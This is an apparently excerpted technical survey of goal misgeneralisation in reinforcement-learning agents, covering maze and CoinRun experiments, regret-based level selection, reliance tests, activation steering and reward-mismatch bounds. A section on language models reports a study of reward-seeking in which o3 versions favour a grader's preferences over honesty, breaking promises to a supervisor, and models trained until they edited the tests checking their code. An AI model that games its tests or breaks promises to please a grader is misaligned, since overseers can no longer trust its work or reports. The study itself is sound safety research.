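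The second experiment used a maze in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Other researchers later examined the inside of a network trained with the cheese always in the corner, and its goal is still disputed.

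Agents in CoinRun needed less variation. Shah and colleagues found that agents could collect coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over its last 20%. A developer can't assume that a little variation near the usual place will also be enough in a new environment.

The goals in these experiments were always visible. If an agent can ignore a coin in plain view because the coin's position was predictable during training, a predictable position is likely to matter at least as much when the agent cannot see the goal.

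Giving the critic the goal's location, as in the previous section, does not remove the problem either. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun critic, which saw the same images as the policy, gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A critic that receives the goal's coordinates could also learn to value the usual location instead of the goal if those coordinates hardly vary.

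### A partner that was always right

Agents can also learn proxies other than position. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, chosen at random at the start of each episode. The environment sometimes contained a bot programmed to visit the spheres in the correct order. The agent earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, but no reward for following the bot. The bot could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order.

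Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it kept following the partner as the penalties mounted and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

The agent could have detected its mistake, because it observed its past rewards, including the penalties. Unlike the signal that a distance reward leaks during training, these rewards were still available in the test, and they directly indicated that the agent was visiting the wrong spheres. A likely reason it ignored them is that its partners had always been right in training, so it had no practice at leaving a partner that was wrong. Giving the agent an accurate reward as an input is therefore not enough, and some training episodes must also require it to act on that reward when it contradicts the agent's usual cue.

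A sign in the corridor illustrates what such episodes would cost. With a sign that always points to the correct end, the agent averages 3 steps, as if it could see the goal. If the sign is wrong in 10% of episodes, it is still best to follow it first and turn back when necessary, which takes

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 steps

An agent trained this way would need 9 steps on average with a sign that was always wrong, but it would arrive.

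For the sphere task, the researchers who built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues agree that more varied training is a natural remedy, but they warn that developers will struggle to anticipate every feature that should vary. Episode length can be one such feature. In another of their tasks, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. A search agent trained only on short episodes might similarly never experience the later part of a long search.

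### Choosing levels by regret

If exceptions to the usual placement are rare, random sampling seldom produces them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that looks for them. They call one complete arrangement of walls, starting position and goal a level, and define the regret of policy π in level θ as

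G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the average return, so regret is how far the policy's average return falls below that of the best policy for that level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary (here a program that selects levels) searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent always goes to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, so the adversary should select such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

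Selecting the levels with the lowest scores would work less well than selecting those with the highest regret. In some mazes, walls block the way to the cheese, so every policy scores 0. Regret is also 0 in those mazes because no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret does not favor them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each kind of training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training that ends within ε of the best average return can still produce a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if exceptions make up at most a fraction ε of the levels. By contrast, a policy that can see the level and is within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels.

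They tested random sampling against two ways of selecting levels by regret:

- Prioritised level replay alternates between drawing new levels at random and training on a stored collection, and keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into an exception.

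The programs estimated regret in two ways. One took the highest return the agent had achieved on a level and subtracted its current average. The other calculated the best possible return from the maze itself.

The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in the first of three environments and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests, and mazes usually had 3 keys and 10 chests but occasionally had 10 keys and 3 chests. When there were more keys than chests, an agent with the wrong goal would waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

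In the corner and key tasks, agents trained with random sampling pursued the wrong goal until exceptions made up about 10% of levels. In the dish task, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner task. ACCEL with the calculated best return was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

The other combinations failed when exceptions became too rare. A method that can only replay or slightly edit existing levels has no exceptions to train on if none exist, but ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits were allowed to create them. Regret-based training did worst in the key task, where ACCEL with the estimate from past returns did worse than random sampling. Agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate of the achievable return was too low and ACCEL did not select those mazes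 more often.

### Regret when the goal is hidden

The agents in these tests saw the whole maze, including the cheese. Regret is harder to use when the goal is hidden, because some of it is unavoidable. In the corridor, regret is the number of extra steps the agent takes compared with walking directly to the goal. An agent that searches the near end first has a regret of 0 if the goal is there and 4 if it is not, because it takes 8 steps instead of 4. Searching the far end first gives a regret of 0 if the goal is there and 8 if it is not, because the agent takes 10 steps instead of 2. The adversary can always put the goal at the end the agent searches second.

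Searching the near end first with probability two-thirds, and the far end first otherwise, gives the lowest worst-case regret. The expected regret is then 8/3 (about 2.67) steps, whichever end the goal is at. An agent with this policy has learned to turn round, but it no longer makes good use of where the goal usually is. If the goal is at +4 in 95% of deployed episodes, the agent averages 6.57 steps, compared with 4.30 for one that searches the far end first.

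Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding a term g to the allowed shortfall. This term is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret under the deployment distribution. For the 95% example, g = 2.67 − 0.40 = 2.27, which equals the number of steps lost. They suggest a refined decision rule by Beukman and colleagues (2024) as a way to address this weakness.

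Estimating regret from past returns can also hide levels that the agent always fails. If the agent always goes to the far end and stays there, it never reaches a goal at the near end. Its highest recorded return on that level is then a failure, so the estimated regret is 0 and the program would discard the level as if it were impossible. Calculating the best return from the goal's true location avoids this but counts bad luck as regret. For hidden goals, regret-based selection therefore seems more useful for finding neglected places than for deciding how often to put the goal in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it on a hidden goal.

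### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train agents in stages, for example with a visible goal first and a hidden one later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined how an earlier stage affects what an agent pursues afterwards. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

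The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve trained on one object each, and the other 96 were copies of these that then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which object the agent reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects and ran 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that never appeared as goals in training.

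Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score for that agent, then used the scores to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the more frequent choice correctly for 89.7% of pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It shows that an agent's choices fit a single ranking, but it doesn't show that the agent's training history predicts them.

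A separate model predicted agents' choices from their training history. The table shows its average error on agents not used to fit it, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual choices.

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.153 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| Only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 |

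Agents trained on one goal and then another continued to favour features of the first, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. The order of the goals had little effect overall, but reversing it could change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature.

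Brown and Young placed the objects at random and did not hide any goals, so applying their results to a visible stage followed by a hidden one is an inference. If the goal is always in the same corner during the visible stage, the agent may learn to value the corner as well as the goal's appearance. When the goal is then hidden, the agent can still see the corner, and may keep preferring it even if the goal moves around in the second stage. Varying the goal's placement from the first episode would be safer.

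Given the shared-feature result, an attraction to the goal's appearance learned in the visible stage might slow learning in the hidden stage. The goal looks the same in both stages once the agent has found it, but in the hidden stage the agent must also learn to value new things, such as an unopened door. The effect could be weak, because the goal's appearance doesn't help an agent that can't yet see it. An earlier visible stage helped the followers in ColorGrid, so this possible effect is not a reason to avoid one.

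The study is also limited because Brown and Young used one kind of network, which had no memory, and trained each agent only once, though the many combinations of goals partly make up for this.

### Choosing the placements

A developer can use these results to decide where to put the goal before training starts.

1. List what predicts the goal's location in the training environments. This includes its absolute position, its distance and direction from the start, nearby landmarks, other agents, and how long it usually takes to reach.
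2. Decide which of these relationships will hold at deployment. Keep the dependable ones, because they make the search faster. Break the others by choosing the two features independently, or at least by including exceptions.
3. Make sure each exception requires different behaviour. If the corridor's goal were sometimes at +2, an agent on its way to +4 would run into it, so those episodes would not penalise the habit.
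4. Include the exceptions from the start and in every stage. About 10% is a reasonable first share. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would have been too low for random sampling in two of the three tasks of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.
5. Keep some arrangements out of training altogether, and don't use them to adjust the method.

Choosing the share of exceptions takes more care when the goal is hidden. Adding random placements can then change the best search order, as relabelling can, whereas the best policy with visible cheese is always to go to the cheese. Suppose the corridor's goal will be at the near end in 30% of deployed episodes, so the agent should search the far end first. If the developer replaces 10% of training episodes with fair-coin placements, the near end's share rises to 32%, and the best order stays the same. Replacing 20% raises the share to 34%, which is above the one-third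 threshold, so searching the near end first becomes best in training.

If the usual goal location differs from one building to another, the agent cannot store it in its weights, but it can learn it from experience in each building. Suppose the goal is at the near end 90% of the time in half the training corridors, and only 10% of the time in the other half. An agent that remembers one earlier episode in the same corridor can first check the end where it found the goal. It averages 4.08 steps in the second episode, compared with 5 for an agent without that memory. The agent also has to revise its expectation when the goal turns up elsewhere.

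An agent that can see cheese should go to it even in a part of the maze where cheese never appeared in training. But if a hidden goal is never in the kitchen during training, the best policy for those episodes is never to search the kitchen, so failing to find a goal there in testing would not show that the agent had learned badly. The developer should hold out combinations of room and layout rather than whole rooms. The goal can be in the kitchen in some training houses and in the bedroom in others, and the test can use new houses and the held-out combinations.

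One test set should keep the training frequencies, to measure how much the agent gains from expecting the goal in its usual place. Another should leave that place empty in every episode, to check that the agent keeps searching. The developer can compare both results with those of a simple program that goes to the usual place and stops, just as Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to measure how often the agent reached it by chance. In the second set, the program will find the goal only when the goal lies on its route.

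## Testing what the trained policy relies on

An agent that finds the goal in every test may be relying on information that it won't have later. For example, the test environment might supply a reward that depends on the distance to the goal, or the goal might always be beside a landmark that the developer forgot to vary. To find out what the agent uses, the developer has to change one thing at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

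### Reliance and incentives

A policy relies on a variable if changing that variable alone changes its behaviour. Suppose the policy has observed history h, and the developer changes the variable from x to x′. The size of the effect on the next action is

½ Σₐ |π(a | h, x) − π(a | h, x′)|

where π(a | h, x) is the probability of action a. The result is 0 if the change makes no difference, and 1 if the agent now always does something it would never have done before. Take the corridor agent that follows its reward, continuing after +1 and turning round after −1. If the developer replaces a +1 with a −1, the agent's next move is certain to change, so the effect is 1. For an agent that searches the near end first without using the reward, the effect is 0. The figure can differ from one history to another. A maze agent may need the goal's direction at a junction but not in a hallway, so a test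 made only in hallways would miss the reliance.

A high score cannot show what a policy relies on, because the score depends only on what the agent did in the episodes it was given. If the corridor's goal is visible but always at +4, a policy that reads the goal's location and a policy that always walks right both take 4 steps, and running more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

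Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective*, defined a related property called a response incentive, which belongs to the task rather than to the trained policy. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to some change in it. For a single decision, they showed that a developer can check for this in a causal diagram by deleting the observations that cannot help the agent, then looking for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision.

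A task can have a response incentive for a variable that the trained policy doesn't rely on. In ColorGrid, the best follower would respond to the goal colour, but the trained followers collected every block or none. A policy can also rely on a variable when there is no incentive to. If the visible goal is always at +4, the agent doesn't need to look at it, but training may still produce a policy that goes wherever the goal is. Varying the goal's placement creates an incentive to respond to it. So does leaking the distance into the policy's input, because a blind agent can't match the score of one that uses the leak. But training seldom reaches an exactly optimal policy, so an incentive is only a reason to expect reliance.

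### Moving the goal, removing it and restoring a cue

The obvious way to test whether a policy relies on a visible goal is to move the goal, and this test revealed CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. But if the goal is hidden, moving it should not change the agent's behavior until the agent has observed some evidence of where the goal is.

The developer can check this exactly by running the policy twice with the same start and the same random numbers, but with the goal in different places. In the corridor, an agent that begins by searching the near end steps left twice in both runs. If the runs diverge before the agent reaches an end, information about the goal's location is leaking to the agent. This test can reveal a leak even when the agent wastes so many steps that its score looks no better than a blind search. It doesn't show how the information gets in, and identical runs don't show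 that the agent can search, because an agent that always walks to the right end and stays there would also produce them.

Removing the goal shows which places the agent checks, and in what order. The agent that always walks right stops at the right end, while a searching agent goes on to the left end. But once the agent has looked everywhere, it is in a situation it never met in training, so its behavior after that is weak evidence of anything.

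The table compares four corridor policies. The third observes the change in distance after each move, and its observed reward is 0 when there is no goal.

| Policy | Goal moved from +4 to −2 | No goal at either end | Observed reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the near end, then the far end | First two moves stay the same | Checks both ends | No change |
| Walk right and stay | Moves stay the same | Stops at the far end | No change |
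| Step left, continue after +1, otherwise turn round | Second move changes | Shuttles between 0 and −1 | Goes to the wrong end |
| Goal in view, walk to it | First move changes | Depends on what the input then contains | No change |

Moving the goal gives a different result for each of these policies but doesn't show where a policy gets its information about the goal. Reversing the observed reward helps show this, because it changes the behaviour of only the policy that follows the reward.

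The developer can also restore a hidden cue. Suppose an agent was trained first with the goal's location as an input and then with that input set to zeros, and the developer now supplies the true location again. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it still relies on the input when the input is useful. This also shows that the agent can reach a known location, so its failures with the goal hidden are failures to search. If the agent keeps searching as before, it does not rely on the input, perhaps because the second stage of training removed that reliance.

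Erratic movement is harder to interpret, because a network may respond arbitrarily to input values that were absent from training. Supplying a false location helps, because an agent that goes there is treating the input as a location, while one disturbed by an unfamiliar number is unlikely to go there. Restoring a cue can't show how well the agent searches without it. Relying on a cue isn't harmful if that input will always be empty at deployment, but it is a risk if something else, such as an out-of-date map, can fill the input.

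### Changing the observed reward

If the policy receives its last reward as an input, the developer can set that input to 0 to test whether the policy relies on it. This test can mislead if 0 never occurred in training, because two rules that behave identically in training can react differently to zeros, as in the corridor. It is better to substitute rewards recorded when the goal was at the other end, because the agent has seen all of those values before. An agent that follows the reward will then go to the wrong end, while one that searches blindly will behave as before.

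An agent can be right to rely on the reward. If it will be rewarded for reaching the goal when deployed, it should use that reward to remember where the goal was. Shah and colleagues' agent had the opposite problem, because it kept following an unreliable partner even though it observed its penalties.

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a fuller version of this test. He wanted to know whether trained agents store their goals internally or pick them up from something in the environment. The proposal has four steps:

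1. Train an agent with memory, and include the previous step's reward in its observation.
2. At test time, change the observed reward so that it favours different behaviour.
3. Measure how well the agent does by the original reward and by the new one.
4. Compare it with an agent that never observes its reward, and with an agent that sees in advance what reward each available action would bring.

In a comment below the post, Hubinger described the results he would expect in the pure cases. If the goal is stored in the policy, the agent should score well on the original reward and badly on the new one, or badly on both. If the agent gets its goal from the observed reward, it should score badly on the original and well on the new one. A low score on both is hard to interpret because the false signal might simply have broken the policy. He also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or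 first passing it through a randomly initialised network, either of which would help show how clear the signal has to be before agents come to depend on it.

When the goal is hidden, an agent may perform well on the new reward because it uses the reward as evidence of where the goal is, or because it pursues the reward itself. The corridor agent that goes to the wrong end when its reward is reversed could be doing either. To tell these apart, the developer could train an agent that sometimes sees the goal, then show it the goal at one end while the observed reward points to the other. An agent that uses the reward only as evidence should go to the goal it can see.

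Even a clear result would not show why the agent follows the signal. Hubinger distinguishes between an agent whose goal is defined by something it has learned about the world, such as what people value, and an agent that pursues the same thing only to avoid being changed. Both might follow the new reward in this test.

### Altering an internal representation

Developers can also look for the goal's location inside the network. They usually start by training a simple model, called a probe, to predict the location from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the policy may not use it. In the three-room experiment of Kamienny and colleagues, the agent whose memory best revealed its position still often failed to reach the goal. To find out whether the policy uses a representation, the developer has to change that representation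 and see whether the agent behaves differently.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, ran such a test with a hidden goal. Their agent explored a square arena 2.5 metres wide until it found an unmarked goal, whose location was random in each episode. The program then moved the agent to another random place, and the agent had to return to the goal as many times as it could. Part of the network tracked the agent's position with a code resembling the activity of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Each time the agent reached the goal, the program saved the current code and gave it to the policy as a record of where the goal was.

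When Banino and colleagues replaced this goal code with the code for another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled there. Rodents behave similarly in the water maze when researchers take the platform away. The policy therefore relied on the code and treated it as a location. The agent may have kept circling because the goal never moved within a training episode, so it had no practice at abandoning a stored location.

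Banino and colleagues also trained an agent without the goal code, and it performed only as well as a standard agent with no position code. This shows that the code helps an agent learn the task. It is weaker evidence about what the original policy relies on, because the second agent never learned to use the code. Silencing units in a trained network tested this more directly. To prepare for that test, they trained the network with incomplete goal codes, because a network that had always received the whole code might have failed no matter which units they silenced.

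| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| The most grid-like quarter | 126.1 |
| A random quarter | 152.5 |
| Units with several patches of activity but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

The lower score in the first row suggests that the grid-like units contribute more than the others. Probes also decoded the goal's distance and direction from the policy's memory. The agent headed for the goal more accurately when the probes' errors were smaller, but the correlations were only about 0.22, and correlation alone doesn't show that the policy used this information.

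### Steering the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at how these grids changed, and found eleven channels that tracked its position.

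To test whether the policy used the eleven channels, the researchers replaced the activations in all of them with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, at the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly convey the cheese's location, but they also have some effect through other features of the maze.

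The choice of measure made a large difference. An earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), reported the average change in action probabilities over whole mazes. For the eleven channels, this was 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place. Turner considered these results somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the channels conveyed only the cheese's location. Such an average includes many squares where only one move makes sense, so it can hide a large effect at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

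The team could also steer the agent. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the direct path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

(π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average per-step probability was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.695 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time.

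Steering worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers guessed that it would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Moving the actual cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found. In general, if silencing or editing part of a network hardly changes the agent's behaviour, another part may be doing the same job.

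Another edit subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese. The agent then mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the difference had no comparable effect. Turner and colleagues found that a difference calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that the edit hides cheese at a particular location rather than reducing a general attraction to it. One commenter asked why the researchers called such a channel part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that any motivation must be made of simpler parts like this, and that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Under either interpretation, the edits show that the network uses the cheese's location, but not that the researchers could give the agent a different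 kind of goal.

### Does this agent want to go to the corner?

The maze agent sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and it often stops short of the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore object to the common summary that it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, because this doesn't describe the policy. Mini and colleagues found that the agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes even when the cheese is outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

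Part of their objection is about training. An agent that went to the corner square and stopped would have earned the full reward only if the cheese had always been there. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so such an agent would often have missed it, and this policy must also have learned something about cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner and to the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for walking distance, although the agent always sees the whole maze.

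The best reply is that goal misgeneralisation does not require a goal as simple as "go to the corner", since Langosco and colleagues' definition allows goals of any complexity. The goal "go to the top-right region, and take the cheese when it is near" would earn the full reward in training and often fail elsewhere, which is roughly what the agent does. The objection therefore undermines the simple description of the agent's goal, but not the diagnosis of goal misgeneralisation. In another comment on the post, Turner argued that the result refutes the view that training selects whatever goals maximise reward, with the network's other tendencies only breaking ties. A commenter doubted that anyone held that view, since it would imply that training favours networks that memorise their training data.

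Going to the region where the goal usually is, and taking the goal if it comes into range, would be a reasonable way to start searching for a hidden goal. A label such as "corner-seeking" leaves out the more important question of whether the agent then looks elsewhere. This network has no memory, so it couldn't keep track of where it had looked.

Other networks can represent their targets differently. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the way to a gem. In a 2026 study, researchers trained a small network on this game and then removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. It still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The network used the same channels for all targets, and their average activation indicated which target came next. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first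 94% of the time.

Probes identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy in the middle layers, but did no better than chance in the final layer, which determines the agent's moves. A probe can therefore fail even though the policy has the information, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the policy uses it. The study covers only one small network. Many of the edits also pushed activations far outside their normal range, so the agent may have changed course through a mechanism it doesn't use in ordinary play.

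### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Language models raise a similar question to Hubinger's. Many are trained with a grader, an automatic process that scores their answers, and a model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Scores can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model trying to satisfy the grader and a model trying to help the user will give the same answer.

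The simplest test would be to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which this revealed reward-seeking. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4 when the prompt asked for a random odd number but included a stray block of text indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. But models can disbelieve such text, or recognise it as a test and behave as they think the testers want.

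Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training:

1. Choose a neutral feature f of computer code and its alternative ¬f, such as two ways of building a list in Python.
2. Write thousands of documents, including news articles and internal memos, in which the grader G prefers f and another authority D prefers ¬f. D can be the users or OpenAI's leadership, for example. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them.
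3. Write a second set with the preferences swapped, and train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and record R, the proportion of answers that contain f.

The gap between the copies is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. The second authority is necessary because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference to serve the users. This happened in early experiments with one authority at a time.

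Subtracting percentages can understate the effect when one rate is close to 0 or 100%. Højmark and colleagues therefore also use log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting.

The researchers first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the check was only partly successful.

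They then measured four versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks but less certain on two of the other main sets.

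The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its work. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

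| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it trained on any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed the rate little, while believing that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the broken promises. This would make sense if the late version already assumed that graders reward finished work.

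The method also gave larger gaps for models that had learned to cheat. The safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their answers. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average gap on short Python tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned less from the training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without taking the grader into account. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than a single way of cheating.

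A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a new model might show no gap because the documents failed to change its beliefs. A model may also recall the new belief when asked directly but fail to apply it in a complicated task. The size of the gap also depends on how convincing the documents are for each authority, though this matters less when comparing versions of one model trained on the same documents.

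The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. Future models may be able to detect an implanted belief and could then hide the preference the test is meant to reveal.

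## Judging a policy when the training and evaluation rewards differ

A policy can rely on the right information and still score poorly on the evaluation reward, which determines whether the policy is useful. This has three common causes, each of which needs a different fix.

- The training reward paid for the wrong thing. The corridor agent that earned +3 for every step towards the goal shuttled between two cells because shuttling really was the best way to earn that reward. The developer has to change the reward.
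- The policy learned a proxy for a correct reward, which is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that always found the goal at +4 may keep going there after the goal moves. The developer has to vary the placements, and a new reward would not help.
- The policy lacks information that it had in training. An agent that read the goal's location from its input, or followed a distance signal, may never have learned to search. It needs training with the goal hidden.

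Reward hacking, in the strict sense, is one way a training reward can reinforce the wrong behavior. The agent gets a high measured reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure.

### Four scores instead of two

Developers often compare a policy's training reward in training conditions with its evaluation reward in deployment conditions. Both the reward function and the information available to the policy differ between these scores, so either could cause a drop. It is better to run the same frozen policy with the goal visible and with the goal hidden, and to record both rewards in every episode. The goal is "visible" when the policy gets all the information about it that it had in training, including any observed distance reward, and "hidden" when the policy gets only what it will have at deployment.

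The scores in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has learned to drive to a charging dock in simulated flats. During training, its input included the dock's location and its reward was based on distance. At deployment it won't have the location, and the evaluation reward is 1 if it docks within 200 steps and 0 otherwise. The developer tests it with the dock in new places. Scores are scaled so that an agent moving at random gets 0 and the best known policy with the same information gets 100.

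| Invented scores, dock in new places | Goal visible | Goal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 96 | 41 |
| Evaluation reward | 90 | 22 |

The usual comparison would show only that the score fell from 96 to 22. The other two scores help explain the fall. With the dock visible, switching to the evaluation reward lowers the score by 6 points, so the distance reward taught the agent to dock well enough when it knew where to go. Hiding the dock then lowers the score by another 68 points. The main problem is the missing information, so the developer should train with the dock hidden before working on the reward.

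If the two scores with the dock visible had been 96 and 25, the agent would have been earning training reward for something other than docking. If all four scores were low with the dock in new places but high with it in its usual place, the agent would probably have learned to go to that place instead of finding the dock. It might also lack the skill to cope with unfamiliar layouts, so the developer should check whether it drives capably to the old location when the dock has moved. The developer needs all four scores for both usual and new placements, because a proxy can't be detected while it coincides with the goal.

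The drop in the table can't be divided exactly between the two changes. Changing the reward first lowers the score by 6 points and hiding the dock then lowers it by 68, but in the other order hiding the dock lowers it by 55 and changing the reward by 19. The two changes interact because an agent that never finds the dock can still earn distance reward by passing near it.

An agent that can't see the goal should be compared with the best possible agent that can't see it either. In the corridor, the best agent takes 3 steps on average when it sees the goal and 5 when it doesn't, so an agent that averages 5 steps with the goal hidden is searching as well as possible. Comparing it with the agent that sees the goal would wrongly treat the 2 extra steps as a fault in its search.

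A training reward can be flawed even if the agent does well when it can see the goal. For example, when the corridor's goal is at the near end in 36% of episodes, a training reward of minus the distance favours the slower search order. An agent that can see the goal walks straight to it under either reward, so the error appears only when the goal is hidden. The agent then gets a perfect training score but a slightly lower evaluation score.

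### How much a difference in reward can cost

A developer may want to know in advance how much harm a slightly wrong reward could do. There is a standard bound for this. Let J_T(π) and J_E(π) be the average returns of policy π under the training and evaluation rewards, and suppose that the two rewards never differ by more than ε at any step. Adding up the discounted differences gives, for every policy,

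|J_T(π) − J_E(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Now let π_T be the best policy for the training reward and π_E the best for the evaluation reward. The loss from using π_T can be split into three parts:

J_E(π_E) − J_E(π_T) = [J_E(π_E) − J_T(π_E)] + [J_T(π_E) − J_T(π_T)] + [J_T(π_T) − J_E(π_T)]

The middle bracket is at most 0, because no policy beats π_T on the training reward. Each of the others is at most ε / (1 − γ), so

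J_E(π_E) − J_E(π_T) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. If the whole task is worth 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the rewards agree to within 0.0005 at every step.

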